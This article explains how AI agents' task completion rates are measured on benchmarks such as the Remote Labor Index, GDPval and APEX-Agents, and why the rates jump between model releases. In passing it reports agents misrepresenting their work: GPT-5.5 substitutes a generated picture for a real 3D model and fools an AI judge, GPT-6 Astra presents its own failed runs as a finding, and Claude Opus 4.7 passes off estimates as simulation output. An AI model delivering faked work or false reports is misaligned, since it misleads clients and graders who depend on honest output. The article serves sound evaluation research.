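# Task completion rates of AI agents: how they are measured and why they jump between model releases

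## What a task completion rate is

A task completion rate is the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that an AI system finishes well enough to count as successes. Researchers use it to measure AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a web browser, a command line or a drawing program rather than only answering in text. The tasks usually resemble paid work, such as fixing a program, drafting a legal memo or editing a video. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for running and grading them.

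These percentages can climb quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the benchmark with the data company Scale AI. In July 2026 the Center reported 15.8% in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, up from a previous best of 4.2%. In November *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gave a figure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, taken from comparisons that its developer, Anthropic, had published.

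The rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, with much of the increase coming in a few large steps. Because the percentage depends on the whole measurement procedure and not only on the model, this rise does not mean that AI models became sixteen times better at freelance work.

### One project, from the brief to the verdict

The benchmark's makers keep most of the projects private but have published ten. One of the ten, a project about an apartment, took a professional 22 hours, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI.

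In the brief, the client asks for three bathroom designs, each with a wall-hung toilet in a marked spot, and six furniture layouts for the apartment. The client supplies a scanned floor plan in metres, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. Each bathroom design needs realistic pictures from at least three viewpoints, including one from above, and the 3D model used to make them. Each furniture layout needs a plan with dimensions in feet and inches. For one chosen layout, the client also wants drawings of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. Finally, the client wants the old floor plan traced to scale as a clean, editable drawing.

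This brief and its input files go to an agent, which is an AI model run in a loop with tools. The model takes in text and images and produces text, but it cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, does that. The harness passes the brief to the model, carries out whatever action the model writes (open this photograph, run this command, click here), and returns the result as text or a screenshot. The model then writes its next action, and the loop continues until the agent submits its work.

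The harness also sets limits on time and spending. In its July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent opened the files, checked them against the brief, and sent the work back for revision until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

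A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A run on the apartment project produces a folder of drawings, pictures and 3D files. The Center for AI Safety shows some of what three models delivered. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was a malformed shape without textures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did better, and Fable 5 had the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three.

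The grader, which decides whether a run succeeded, may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI model. In the Remote Labor Index, described by Mazeika and colleagues, three trained evaluators each compare the agent's files with the professional's and judge whether the work falls short of what a reasonable client would accept, is as good as the professional's, or is better. The majority decides, and either of the last two verdicts counts as a success. Evaluators have about 20 minutes per project and may stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. Because professionals make small mistakes too, evaluators don't penalise an agent for leaving out a minor item that the professional also left out.

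By this standard even Fable 5's apartment fails. The Center for AI Safety states that a client would not accept it as finished work.

### The formula, and three numbers it resembles

Give each task a score *s*, which is 1 if the grader accepts the work and 0 if not. For *N* tasks with one run at each, the completion rate *R* is the average score:

*R* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*

If a benchmark runs each task several times, *s* is the share of that task's runs that succeed. The Remote Labor Index calls its completion rate the automation rate. It has 240 projects, so each accepted project adds about 0.42 percentage points. A rate of 2.5% therefore means six accepted projects, and 15.8% means 38. Scores of 2.08% and 2.50% on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, differ by one project.

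The formula gives no partial credit. A nearly finished apartment project that a client would refuse scores zero, the same as an empty folder. The completion rate therefore differs from the share of a task that gets done, although both are percentages and a reported "65% score" could mean either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results against rubrics, which are written lists of requirements. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but the staff would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a colleague had submitted it, so their completion rate was zero. The models may also have been less than 65% of the way to finishing, since the requirements they met could have been the easy ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six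 models on such tasks. None of them, including Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, met the standard for employees.

People also read the rate as the share of a job that an employer could hand over. This reading is more natural for the Remote Labor Index than for most benchmarks, because its tasks are whole projects. Scale AI describes it as a test of whether AI can be the freelancer, while other tests measure whether it can help one. But a freelancer also has to find out what the client wants and respond when the client changes their mind. The benchmark leaves out work that requires this, and the agent gets one brief and delivers once. Brand and Burnham expect that very high scores on tests of this type would mean people delegate and check more of their work, not that AI had taken over entire professions. Hinchcliffe, who is alarmed about the labour market, likewise warns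 that 41.3% is not an estimate of the share of the world's jobs that will disappear.

Working hours saved are a third quantity, which the completion rate doesn't measure because it counts tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, a project that took a professional 450 hours counts the same as one that took a few. The benchmark's dollar figures suggest how much this can matter. In the first round of tests, the leading agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). OpenAI's GPT-5 completed fewer projects than xAI's Grok 4, but the ones it completed were worth more ($1,180 against $858). The completion rate also leaves out the time people spend checking deliveries, including those they throw away, and the time they save when a failed delivery makes a useful draft.

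### Four influences besides the model

In the formula *s* looks like a fact about the model. It is really the outcome of five things together:

*s* = *f*(model, task, harness and budget, grader, chance)

A change in any of the last four can move the rate while the model stays the same.

A completion rate depends first on the choice of tasks. In Epoch AI's tests, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If they had kept it, the model's completion rate would probably have been above zero.

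The harness affected scores on the Remote Labor Index from the start. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two harnesses, and it completed 1.7% of the projects through a command line and 0.8% with a mouse, a keyboard and screenshots. The first rate is about double the second, but both are so low that the difference is only two projects.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as human evaluators did. For GPT-5.5, the judge's completion rate was 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. The Center's explanation is that catching fakes like the bathroom picture requires opening the 3D file in the right program and looking at the geometry, and current AI models are weak at operating such programs.

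Completion rates also depend on chance, because the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a set of 21 programming tasks and made 63 runs, or three per task. The agent succeeded in 58 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Three of the five failures were therefore on the one task it never solved, and the other two were on tasks it solved in another run. With a single run per task, it could have solved 20, 19 or perhaps 18 tasks.

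An invented example puts these influences side by side. Take a suite of ten freelance tasks and one model, which stays the same throughout.

| Task | Basic harness, strict grader | Better harness, strict grader | Better harness, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the vocals from a song | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Build an interactive chart | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit an eight-minute video | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lay out a printed brochure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
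| Design a bathroom in 3D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw a logo as an editable vector file | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Animate a product demonstration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transcribe a piano recording | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make a browser game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw up a house to scale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Completion rate** | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** |

With the basic harness, the agent has one hour and a command line, and human graders open every file. The agent runs out of time on the video and has no page-layout program for the brochure. The better harness provides that program and a full day, and the agent completes both tasks.

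The completion rate rises from 40% to 60% on the same files because an AI judge has replaced the human judges. The AI judge looks at the pictures without opening the files behind them, so it accepts a bathroom picture that has no proper 3D model and a logo that looks right on the screen but is an ordinary image the client cannot edit.

A reader who saw only the 20% and the 60%, published half a year apart under two different model names, would probably think AI had become three times as capable. Smaller shifts are just as easy to produce. If the agent finishes the video task in only half its runs, the middle column will show 40% on one day and 30% on another. If the makers of the suite drop the chart task as too easy, the first column falls from 20% (two of ten tasks) to 11% (one of nine).

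In practice, the model is rarely the only thing that changes in a benchmark from one release to the next. The following sections cover the other changes one at a time, starting with the choice of tasks.

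## Which tasks are counted

People use a completion rate to judge how well an agent would do on a larger body of work, called the target population, such as all remote freelance projects or everything corporate lawyers do at a computer. Nobody can test an agent on all of that work, so suite developers take tasks from a source, such as a freelance marketplace or a group of hired experts, and discard the ones they can't use. Either step can make the suite easier or harder than the target population.

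Public benchmarks sample only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in the database, or about 5%. They reach 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners.

### From a target population to a task list

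The Remote Labor Index covers remote freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 job categories of Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, and ruled out about a third of them before collecting anything. They left out work that involves physical labour, a team, contact with the client or an open-ended contract. They also left out search engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and most legal work, because the files contain personal information.

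The makers then hired 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. This produced 550 projects, but the makers dropped many as incomplete or unsuitable. The final 240 fall into 23 Upwork categories. Most came from the freelancers, but the makers found about 30 elsewhere online and got permission to use them.

Another rule was that evaluators had to be able to inspect every deliverable in a viewer that runs in a web browser. The viewer can show video, images, audio, documents and many kinds of 3D file, but not desktop applications or the server side of a website, so the suite excludes those kinds of work. Brand and Burnham attribute the suite's lean toward multimedia to this rule. The suite's largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

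Mazeika and colleagues compared their projects with the wider market and found that the average length was close to that of 275 jobs completed by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers. The evidence on the kind of work is weaker, because the researchers classified the names of Upwork's categories, which gives every category the same weight regardless of how many jobs it contains. They note that the actual jobs lean more toward software.

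*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose about five mostly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of the tasks O\*NET lists for it were digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks. An AI model labelled each task as digital or not.

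This gave them 44 occupations. Professionals with at least four years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on their own work. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's main results come only from these. The suite has no manual work and no tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on knowledge that is hard to write down.

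The third suite, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), covers only three occupations: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. The researchers first surveyed 227 of these professionals about how they spend their time. Teams of experts then acted out projects for five to ten days, with one person playing the client, which produced the emails, spreadsheets and slides that a real project leaves behind. The suite has 33 of these simulated projects, called worlds, with an average of 166 files each.

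Experts wrote 480 tasks for these worlds, 160 per occupation. In one, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in a valuation model and the earnings in a separate financial statement. The agent can't search the web. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) records that a revision in July 2026 added connections to outside financial data. Still other makers start with what people already use agents for. ShellBench's tasks, for example, are modelled on logged agent use.

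| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Remote freelance projects | Digital work in 44 occupations | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Source of tasks | Finished projects, mostly for paying clients | Experts, drawing on their own work | Experts, working inside simulated projects |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
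| What the agent gets | A brief and only the files it needs | A request and only the files it needs | A request and a large set of files, most of them irrelevant |
| Usual output | Video, images, audio, 3D models | Office documents and text | A short written answer |

The human times are less precise than they look. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers reported how long their finished projects had taken, and a few very long projects raise the average above the median of 11.5 hours. For GDPval, the experts who wrote the tasks estimated the times and reviewers checked them. An appendix to the GDPval paper gives a median of 5 hours for the 220 public tasks, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a median estimate of 2.34 hours for the same tasks. For APEX-Agents, experts who had not worked on the tasks carried out 96 of them. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70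 hours.

Longer tasks aren't always more valuable. Brand and Burnham say the freelance projects took a long time because they involved fiddly details that people need time to get right. They point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the roughly $600 clients paid for an average project.

### Counting by project, price or hours

The ordinary completion rate gives every task the same weight. Someone who wants to know how much spending or working time AI could take over needs a different count. If each task has a weight *w*, the weighted rate is:

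*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

As before, *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If every *w* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary rate. If *w* is the price of a project, it gives the share of the money, and if *w* is the time a professional needed, it gives the share of the hours. In this invented example, two agents attempt the same five projects:

| Project | Price | Hours | Agent A | Agent B |
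|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the vocals from a song | $50 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Make sound effects for a game | $50 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Build an interactive chart | $200 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Animate a product video | $500 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw up plans for a house | $1,200 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share of projects** | | | **60%** | **20%** |
| **Share of money** | | | **15%** | **25%** |
| **Share of hours** | | | **10%** | **50%** |

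Agent A looks three times as capable as Agent B when counting projects, but only a fifth as capable when counting hours. These figures are all correct, but each measures something different.

Similarly, in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but more valuable ones. Even in the harness with a mouse and keyboard, where GPT-5 completed only two projects, those two were worth as much as Grok 4's five.

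A single project can greatly affect money-based figures. The median project in the suite cost $200, but the most expensive cost $22,500, about 16% of the total value of $143,991. An agent that completed only the most expensive project would earn that 16% with an automation rate of 0.4%. Mazeika and colleagues have prices for 95% of the projects and working times for 84%, and they exclude projects from any calculation that needs a missing number. Some of the prices are a professional's estimate of a fair fee rather than the amount a client paid.

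The same researchers define a second money-based measure, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole bundle of projects falls if the buyer always takes the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human costs)

Suppose each agent attempt in the example costs $10. The buyer gets three projects from Agent A and the video from Agent B, for $40 in total, and pays a person $1,200 for the house plans. The bundle now costs $1,240 instead of $2,000, so autoflation is 38%. Because autoflation pools all the agents tested so far, it can rise when a new agent can do one expensive project that the earlier agents can't, even if the new agent is worse overall.

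The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the buyer knew in advance which projects an agent would get right. This hardly mattered in the first round of tests, when an average attempt cost $2.34. It matters more now that the Center for AI Safety allows up to $150 per project for Claude Fable 5, because half of the projects cost $200 or less when a person did them and the agent fails most of them.

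Scale Labs describes a related measure, cost savings, on its leaderboard page. It is the percentage saved on each project, averaged over all projects, with a failure counting as zero. A $50 project therefore counts as much as a $22,500 one. In the example, cost savings are 51% for Agent A and about 20% for Agent B, so A ranks above B, as it does by completion rate. Autoflation would reverse that ranking if each agent were the only one available, with 13.5% for A and 24.5% for B.

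Weighting tasks by hours changes the completion rate only if agents do better or worse on long tasks than on short ones. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as tasks take people longer, so the weighted rate should be close to the unweighted one or a little higher. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so weighting by hours would lower their scores.

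Even when every task counts equally, a benchmark's makers weight each kind of task by choosing how many to include. APEX-Agents divides its tasks equally among banking, consulting and law. GPT-5 tied for first place on the banking tasks with 27.3%, but it completed only 12.3% of the consulting tasks and 15.3% of the legal ones. Its overall rate of 18.3% put it fifth of eight models. GDPval also weights occupations equally, with 30 tasks for each, regardless of how many people work in them.

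### Keeping the tasks that models fail

Benchmark makers have a good reason to prefer hard tasks. If every model passes a task, it can't show which model is better. But choosing tasks this way also affects the completion rate and how fast it rises.

Suppose a pool of 100 tasks fairly represents some kind of work, and the best model completes 50 of them. The makers of a suite drop those 50 and publish the rest, on which the model scores 0%. A year later, a new model can complete the same 50 tasks and 20 more. The best score has risen from 50% to 70% on the full pool, but from 0% to 40% (20 of 50) on the published suite.

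The Remote Labor Index applied a mild form of this filter. It left out Upwork's content writing category and related ones because AI could already do many of the projects, which would therefore "not provide much information". It did not remove individual projects from other categories for being too easy, but excluding whole categories still lowered the first scores.

Nobody knows how much higher the scores would be if the makers had included more easy work, but a rough calculation gives an idea. If they had added 30 writing projects to the existing 240, and every leading agent had completed all 30, the best score in October 2025 would have been 13.3% (36 of 270) instead of 2.5%. In July 2026 it would have been 25.2% (68 of 270) instead of 15.8%. The rate would have less than doubled instead of growing more than sixfold, but the rise in percentage points would have been almost the same, 11.9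 instead of 13.3. The multiple therefore depends heavily on how much easy work the makers left out, while the rise in points depends on it much less.

The selection was more direct in APEX-Agents. Experts could run three models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) on a draft task and "adversarially iterate", that is, rework the task in response to what the models got right. Brand and Burnham say it's unclear how far this pushed the tasks away from ordinary professional work.

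It may also have affected the ranking. The three models that the experts could use in this way scored 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4%, and only two others scored higher, Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) and GPT-5.2 (23.0%). A suite adjusted to defeat particular models would produce this pattern. But GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as Gemini 3 Pro, which could also explain the higher scores.

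GDPval filtered its tasks less strictly. AI models flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work, and human reviewers decided what to do about them. This may partly explain why scores started much higher on GDPval, although its tasks and grading differ too. At launch, the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

A suite may also never be launched as a benchmark if models do too well on it. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, built in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents saw only screenshots and could act only by clicking and typing. Three models scored 98%, so the company published its findings in December 2026 instead of launching a benchmark.

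Before giving up, the company tried to make the tasks harder by reworking tasks until a model failed, removing shortcuts and giving more weight to the steps that had caused failures. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the best models by how well they used the browser. The top models lost most of their remaining points on two tasks that required following a drawn line. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50. The scores include partial credit, so 98% is not a completion rate, but it still indicates that the models could do nearly all of this work.

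If Artificial Analysis had found a top score of 20%, it would probably have released the benchmark, and people would be citing it as evidence of what agents can't do. Mercor's map has a similar gap because it covers only benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what past AI systems could do rather than by how people perform. A list of current benchmarks therefore makes agents look less capable than a random sample of office work would.

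### Whether a self-contained task can stand for a job

Choosing tasks for their difficulty makes agents look worse, but the format of the tasks probably makes them look better. Because of the format, Brand and Burnham, in their February 2026 review for Epoch AI, don't take even very high scores as a sign that AI can do a whole job.

Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks involve no exchange with a client or manager and are also tidy. In the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, the agent gets all the information it needs and nothing else, whereas an office worker has to find the right files across several systems and many unfinished projects. APEX-Agents does include irrelevant files, but Brand and Burnham could not tell how realistic these invented files are. The tasks in all three suites have no connection to a company's policies and strategy, and the makers have removed personal and confidential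 details, which may simplify the data.

An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues supports part of this. They rewrote GDPval requests to leave out hints such as where to find a number in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. On average, the new requests were 42% as long as the originals. GPT-5 did worse on them and struggled most to work out the missing context. Because the researchers changed little besides the request, the drop is good evidence that clear instructions raise scores. But it comes from a single model, now more than a year old, and later models may cope better.

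Hong tested newer models on Epoch AI's own work, where they had to gather context themselves, and they fell short too. That result is harder to interpret because the type of work and the grading also differ from those in the three suites.

The survey behind APEX-Agents suggests that much professional work falls outside one-shot tasks. The bankers, consultants and lawyers surveyed spent 47% of their time on what the researchers call core activities, such as financial modelling, legal research and drafting. They spent another 38% on meetings, communication and administration. Even the core activities included contact with customers, which a one-shot task can't test.

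A good defense of the Remote Labor Index is that freelance projects do arrive this way. A client sends a stranger a brief and a few files, and pays for the result. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief, price and deliverable. Brand and Burnham accept much of this. They consider the tidy set of files more realistic for freelancing than for office work, since a freelancer starts with little context anyway.

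The suite represents the files in a freelance job better than the conversation with the client. Its briefs came from freelancers who had already finished the work. The suite's makers asked them about anything missing or unclear, then put every brief into the same three-part format, staying close to the client's wording where they could. Because the briefs were checked against finished work, they probably have fewer gaps than the ones clients first send. The makers also excluded the kinds of freelance work that depend most on talking to the client.

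The automation rate is thus most informative about one-off digital projects whose requirements are already settled. A high rate would matter to the people who earn their living from such projects. But Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people on work the rate doesn't cover.

The market is also changing while the suite stays fixed. Most of the projects with known completion dates were finished within the five years before the suite came out. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, with clients asking for AI in more kinds of projects and combining tasks in new ways. A fixed task can also become easier as it ages. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are written from a point in time that has since passed. One is to analyze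 the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

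## What counts as success, and who decides

To calculate a completion rate, someone first has to decide which work is good enough to count. A grader who saw only GPT-5.5's bathroom picture might accept its apartment project. Another grader, checking the project against a list of requirements, might give it half the points, while the client would refuse to pay for it. Benchmark makers therefore have to choose a standard the work must meet and a grader to check whether it does.

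### The main standards

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval compare the agent's work with what a professional produced for the same task. This suits work that has no single right answer, such as a logo or an advertisement, because the evaluator only has to compare the two. But the standard then depends on the quality of the professional's work, so it is lower if the original freelancer was in a hurry.

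Other benchmarks, such as APEX-Agents, use a rubric and require the work to meet every item. Vidgen and colleagues explain that each criterion is a must-have, so an answer that misses one is incomplete. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether coding agents can work like senior engineers. An attempt at one of its 60 tasks passes if it meets every criterion labeled "crux" or "critical", even if it has lesser faults. How strict an all-items standard is therefore depends on which items the benchmark's makers consider essential.

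Software benchmarks mostly rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported fault in a real program. The agent writes a set of code changes, called a patch, and succeeds if the patch passes a set of unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development tasks in computer science, sets thresholds on several measurements, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. Most runs that scored higher overall than the human reference solution still failed because they missed at least one threshold, while some other runs passed with a score no better than the human's. Many of the higher-scoring runs that failed could have passed if the standard had been "at least as good as the human".

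For tasks inside a computer system, the grader can inspect the system's final state. If the request is to change a customer's delivery address, the grader reads the address in the database afterwards and ignores the steps the agent took. TUA-Bench works this way, according to *AgentTime* (2026), a study of agents' running times that lists the grading rules of many benchmarks.

A test that checks only whether an agent changed a customer's address would miss that it also deleted the customer's order history. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on the software companies use to manage customer records, therefore checks the final state, forbidden actions and protected data separately. It also grades the agent's written reply. Every system gave an acceptable reply in more than 77% of the cases where the reply was graded, but this is weak evidence about the records because an agent can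 report a change it never made.

### Where the pass mark sits

Some benchmark makers score the work on a scale and then choose a pass mark. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, passes a run if it scores at least 85% overall and meets a set minimum on every part of the rubric. About 32% of all runs pass, but only 7.38% would if the pass mark were 95%.

The agents' work is identical in both cases, so the higher pass mark alone cuts the rate by more than three quarters. About a quarter of all runs score between the two marks, so a modest improvement in the work could bring many of them up to the higher one. The separate minimum for each part matters much less. Removing it would raise the pass rate only from 31.72% to 32.06%, because work that reaches 85% overall rarely has a very weak part.

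Changing the pass mark affects the agents' scores far more than their ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 comes first at every mark that *EverydayBench* tested, and the rest of the ranking stays similar between 75% and 90%. The ranking is less stable at 95%, partly because so few runs pass. A claim that one agent beat another is therefore more reliable than a claim that an agent completes 55% of everyday tasks.

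Benchmark makers also need a rule for runs that end without a verdict. In *AgentTime*, 56 runs left nothing to grade, and each scored zero. *sudo L7* leaves an attempt out of the pass rate if repeated tries produce no valid grade. Both rules are sensible, since leaving nothing to grade is usually the agent's failure, while a missing grade may be the grader's. But the choice affects the completion rate. If 30 of 100 runs pass and 10 have no verdict, the rate is 30% when those 10 count as failures and 33% when they are excluded.

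### Full success and partial credit

Many benchmarks report an average score as well as a completion rate. The average gives credit for unfinished work, so it can separate two agents that both fail a task. Vidgen and colleagues add that it can be more useful than the pass rate for training, because the model gets a signal whenever it makes progress. Some benchmarks publish only an average score. For example, PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce research papers, has a weighted rubric and no pass rule.

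Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, report both numbers. Their benchmark, led by the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of computer-based work, and about a tenth of them are public. The tasks come largely from projects that experts had already completed. A grading program gives each delivery a score between 0 and 1, and only a 1 is a full pass. At launch in June 2026, the leader by full passes was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a harness called Codex, with these results on the public tasks:

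| Difficulty | Tasks | Full passes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |
| **All** | **152** | **24.0%** | **about 42%** |

The mean of about 42% is weighted by the number of tasks in each of the three groups. The groups overlap slightly, so their sizes add up to more than 152. Either 24% or 42% would be an accurate headline figure for this agent. On the hardest tasks, the agent earned 11.2% of the points without completing any of them.

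The two measures can also rank agents differently. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in their simpler harness, ALE-Claw, and its mean score was higher than Codex's in all three groups, by about three points overall. It fully passed 23.0% of the tasks, slightly fewer than Codex, but the gap is only one or two tasks, so it would be fairer to call that a tie. *EverydayBench* has a clearer example, an agent that ranks seventeenth by mean score and eighth by pass rate. An agent that completes some tasks perfectly and does badly on others can have a higher pass rate and a lower mean than one that does fairly well on everything.

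A partial score isn't a reliable measure of how useful the work is. Most tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* have what Sun and colleagues call a gate, a basic condition such as "the file opens without an error". Work that fails the gate scores zero, however good the rest of it is. The scoring program measures quality only if the work passes the gate.

One task asks the agent to transcribe a recording of orchestral music and submit a printed score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes for playback) and a screenshot. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file but received zero because the grader could not confirm the other two. In another task, the same model had to simulate how molten plastic fills a mould and report the pressures, times and weights. It set up the simulation software correctly but received 0.476 for a results file in which some numbers were its own estimates instead of the simulation's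 output. A musician could have used the MIDI file if its notes were right, but an engineer would have had to redo the simulation to find out which numbers in the results file to trust.

Tests at Epoch AI, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, show how far an average can be from acceptable work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and was given about as much background as a new employee would have. It got one attempt, without human help.

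Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the two models that met 65% of the requirements without delivering anything acceptable. Hong and colleagues give examples of what was wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rubric can give points for running the experiment and writing it up, even though the finding is false. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

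You can't work out a completion rate from an average score without knowing how the points are spread across tasks. An average of 65% can mean that 65 of 100 tasks were completed perfectly and the rest scored zero, or that every task was about two-thirds right. On the easiest group of tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, the mean score was 64.7% and 38.1% of tasks passed in full. At Epoch, the average was almost the same, but no tasks passed in full.

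A drawback of Epoch's standard is that it puts work needing a five-minute correction in the same class as work that someone must redo from scratch. Hong and colleagues accept that the deliveries can be helpful, although a person still has to find and fix each mistake. The 11 tasks also come from a single small organisation with its own house style.

Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, also fell short in Hong's tests of November 2026, although they led Epoch's general index of AI capability at the time.

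### When the grader is wrong

So far the grader has been right about whether the work meets the standard. Real graders make two kinds of mistake: they reject good work and they accept bad work. Let *t* be the true completion rate, *a* the share of good work that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of bad work that it accepts. Then:

observed rate = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

Suppose an agent makes 100 deliveries, 10 of which are good. The grader accepts 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones. It has judged 90 of the 100 deliveries correctly, but it reports a completion rate of 18% when the true rate is 10%. The effect of the same grader depends on how good the agent is:

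| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |

When few deliveries are good, the error in the score depends mostly on *b*, because the grader has more bad work to misjudge. The first results on the Remote Labor Index were this low. With a true rate of 2.5%, a grader that accepted all the good work and just 3% of the bad work would have more than doubled the score. When most deliveries are good, *a* matters more. If the grader rejects a tenth of good work, even a perfect agent can't score above 90%.

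The formula can also be written as *b* + *t* × (*a* − *b*), which makes it easier to see how constant error rates affect measured growth. When the true rate in the table rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, the observed rate rises by only about half, from 11.6% to 18%. A grader with constant error rates therefore makes progress look smaller than it is, but one whose errors become more frequent with newer models can make it look much larger.

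### An AI judge meets newer models

The second problem affected an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety built the judge because human evaluation becomes more expensive as the benchmark grows. The judge, itself an agent, opened the professional's files and the AI's files in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

The Center tuned it by choosing one threshold for all models that brought its acceptance rate on the combined work of four older models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max) close to the human rate. The Center then gave it the work of two newer models not used in the tuning.

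| Work from | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Share of bad work the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | 0% to 3.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 12.4% to 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 11.4% to 20.5% |

The last column applies the formula, treating the human verdicts as correct. People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, and the judge accepted 43. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15 that people accepted, it wrongly accepted 28 of the other 225, or 12.4%. For Opus 4.8, people accepted 20 projects and the judge accepted 45, so the judge wrongly accepted at least 25 of 220, or 11.4%.

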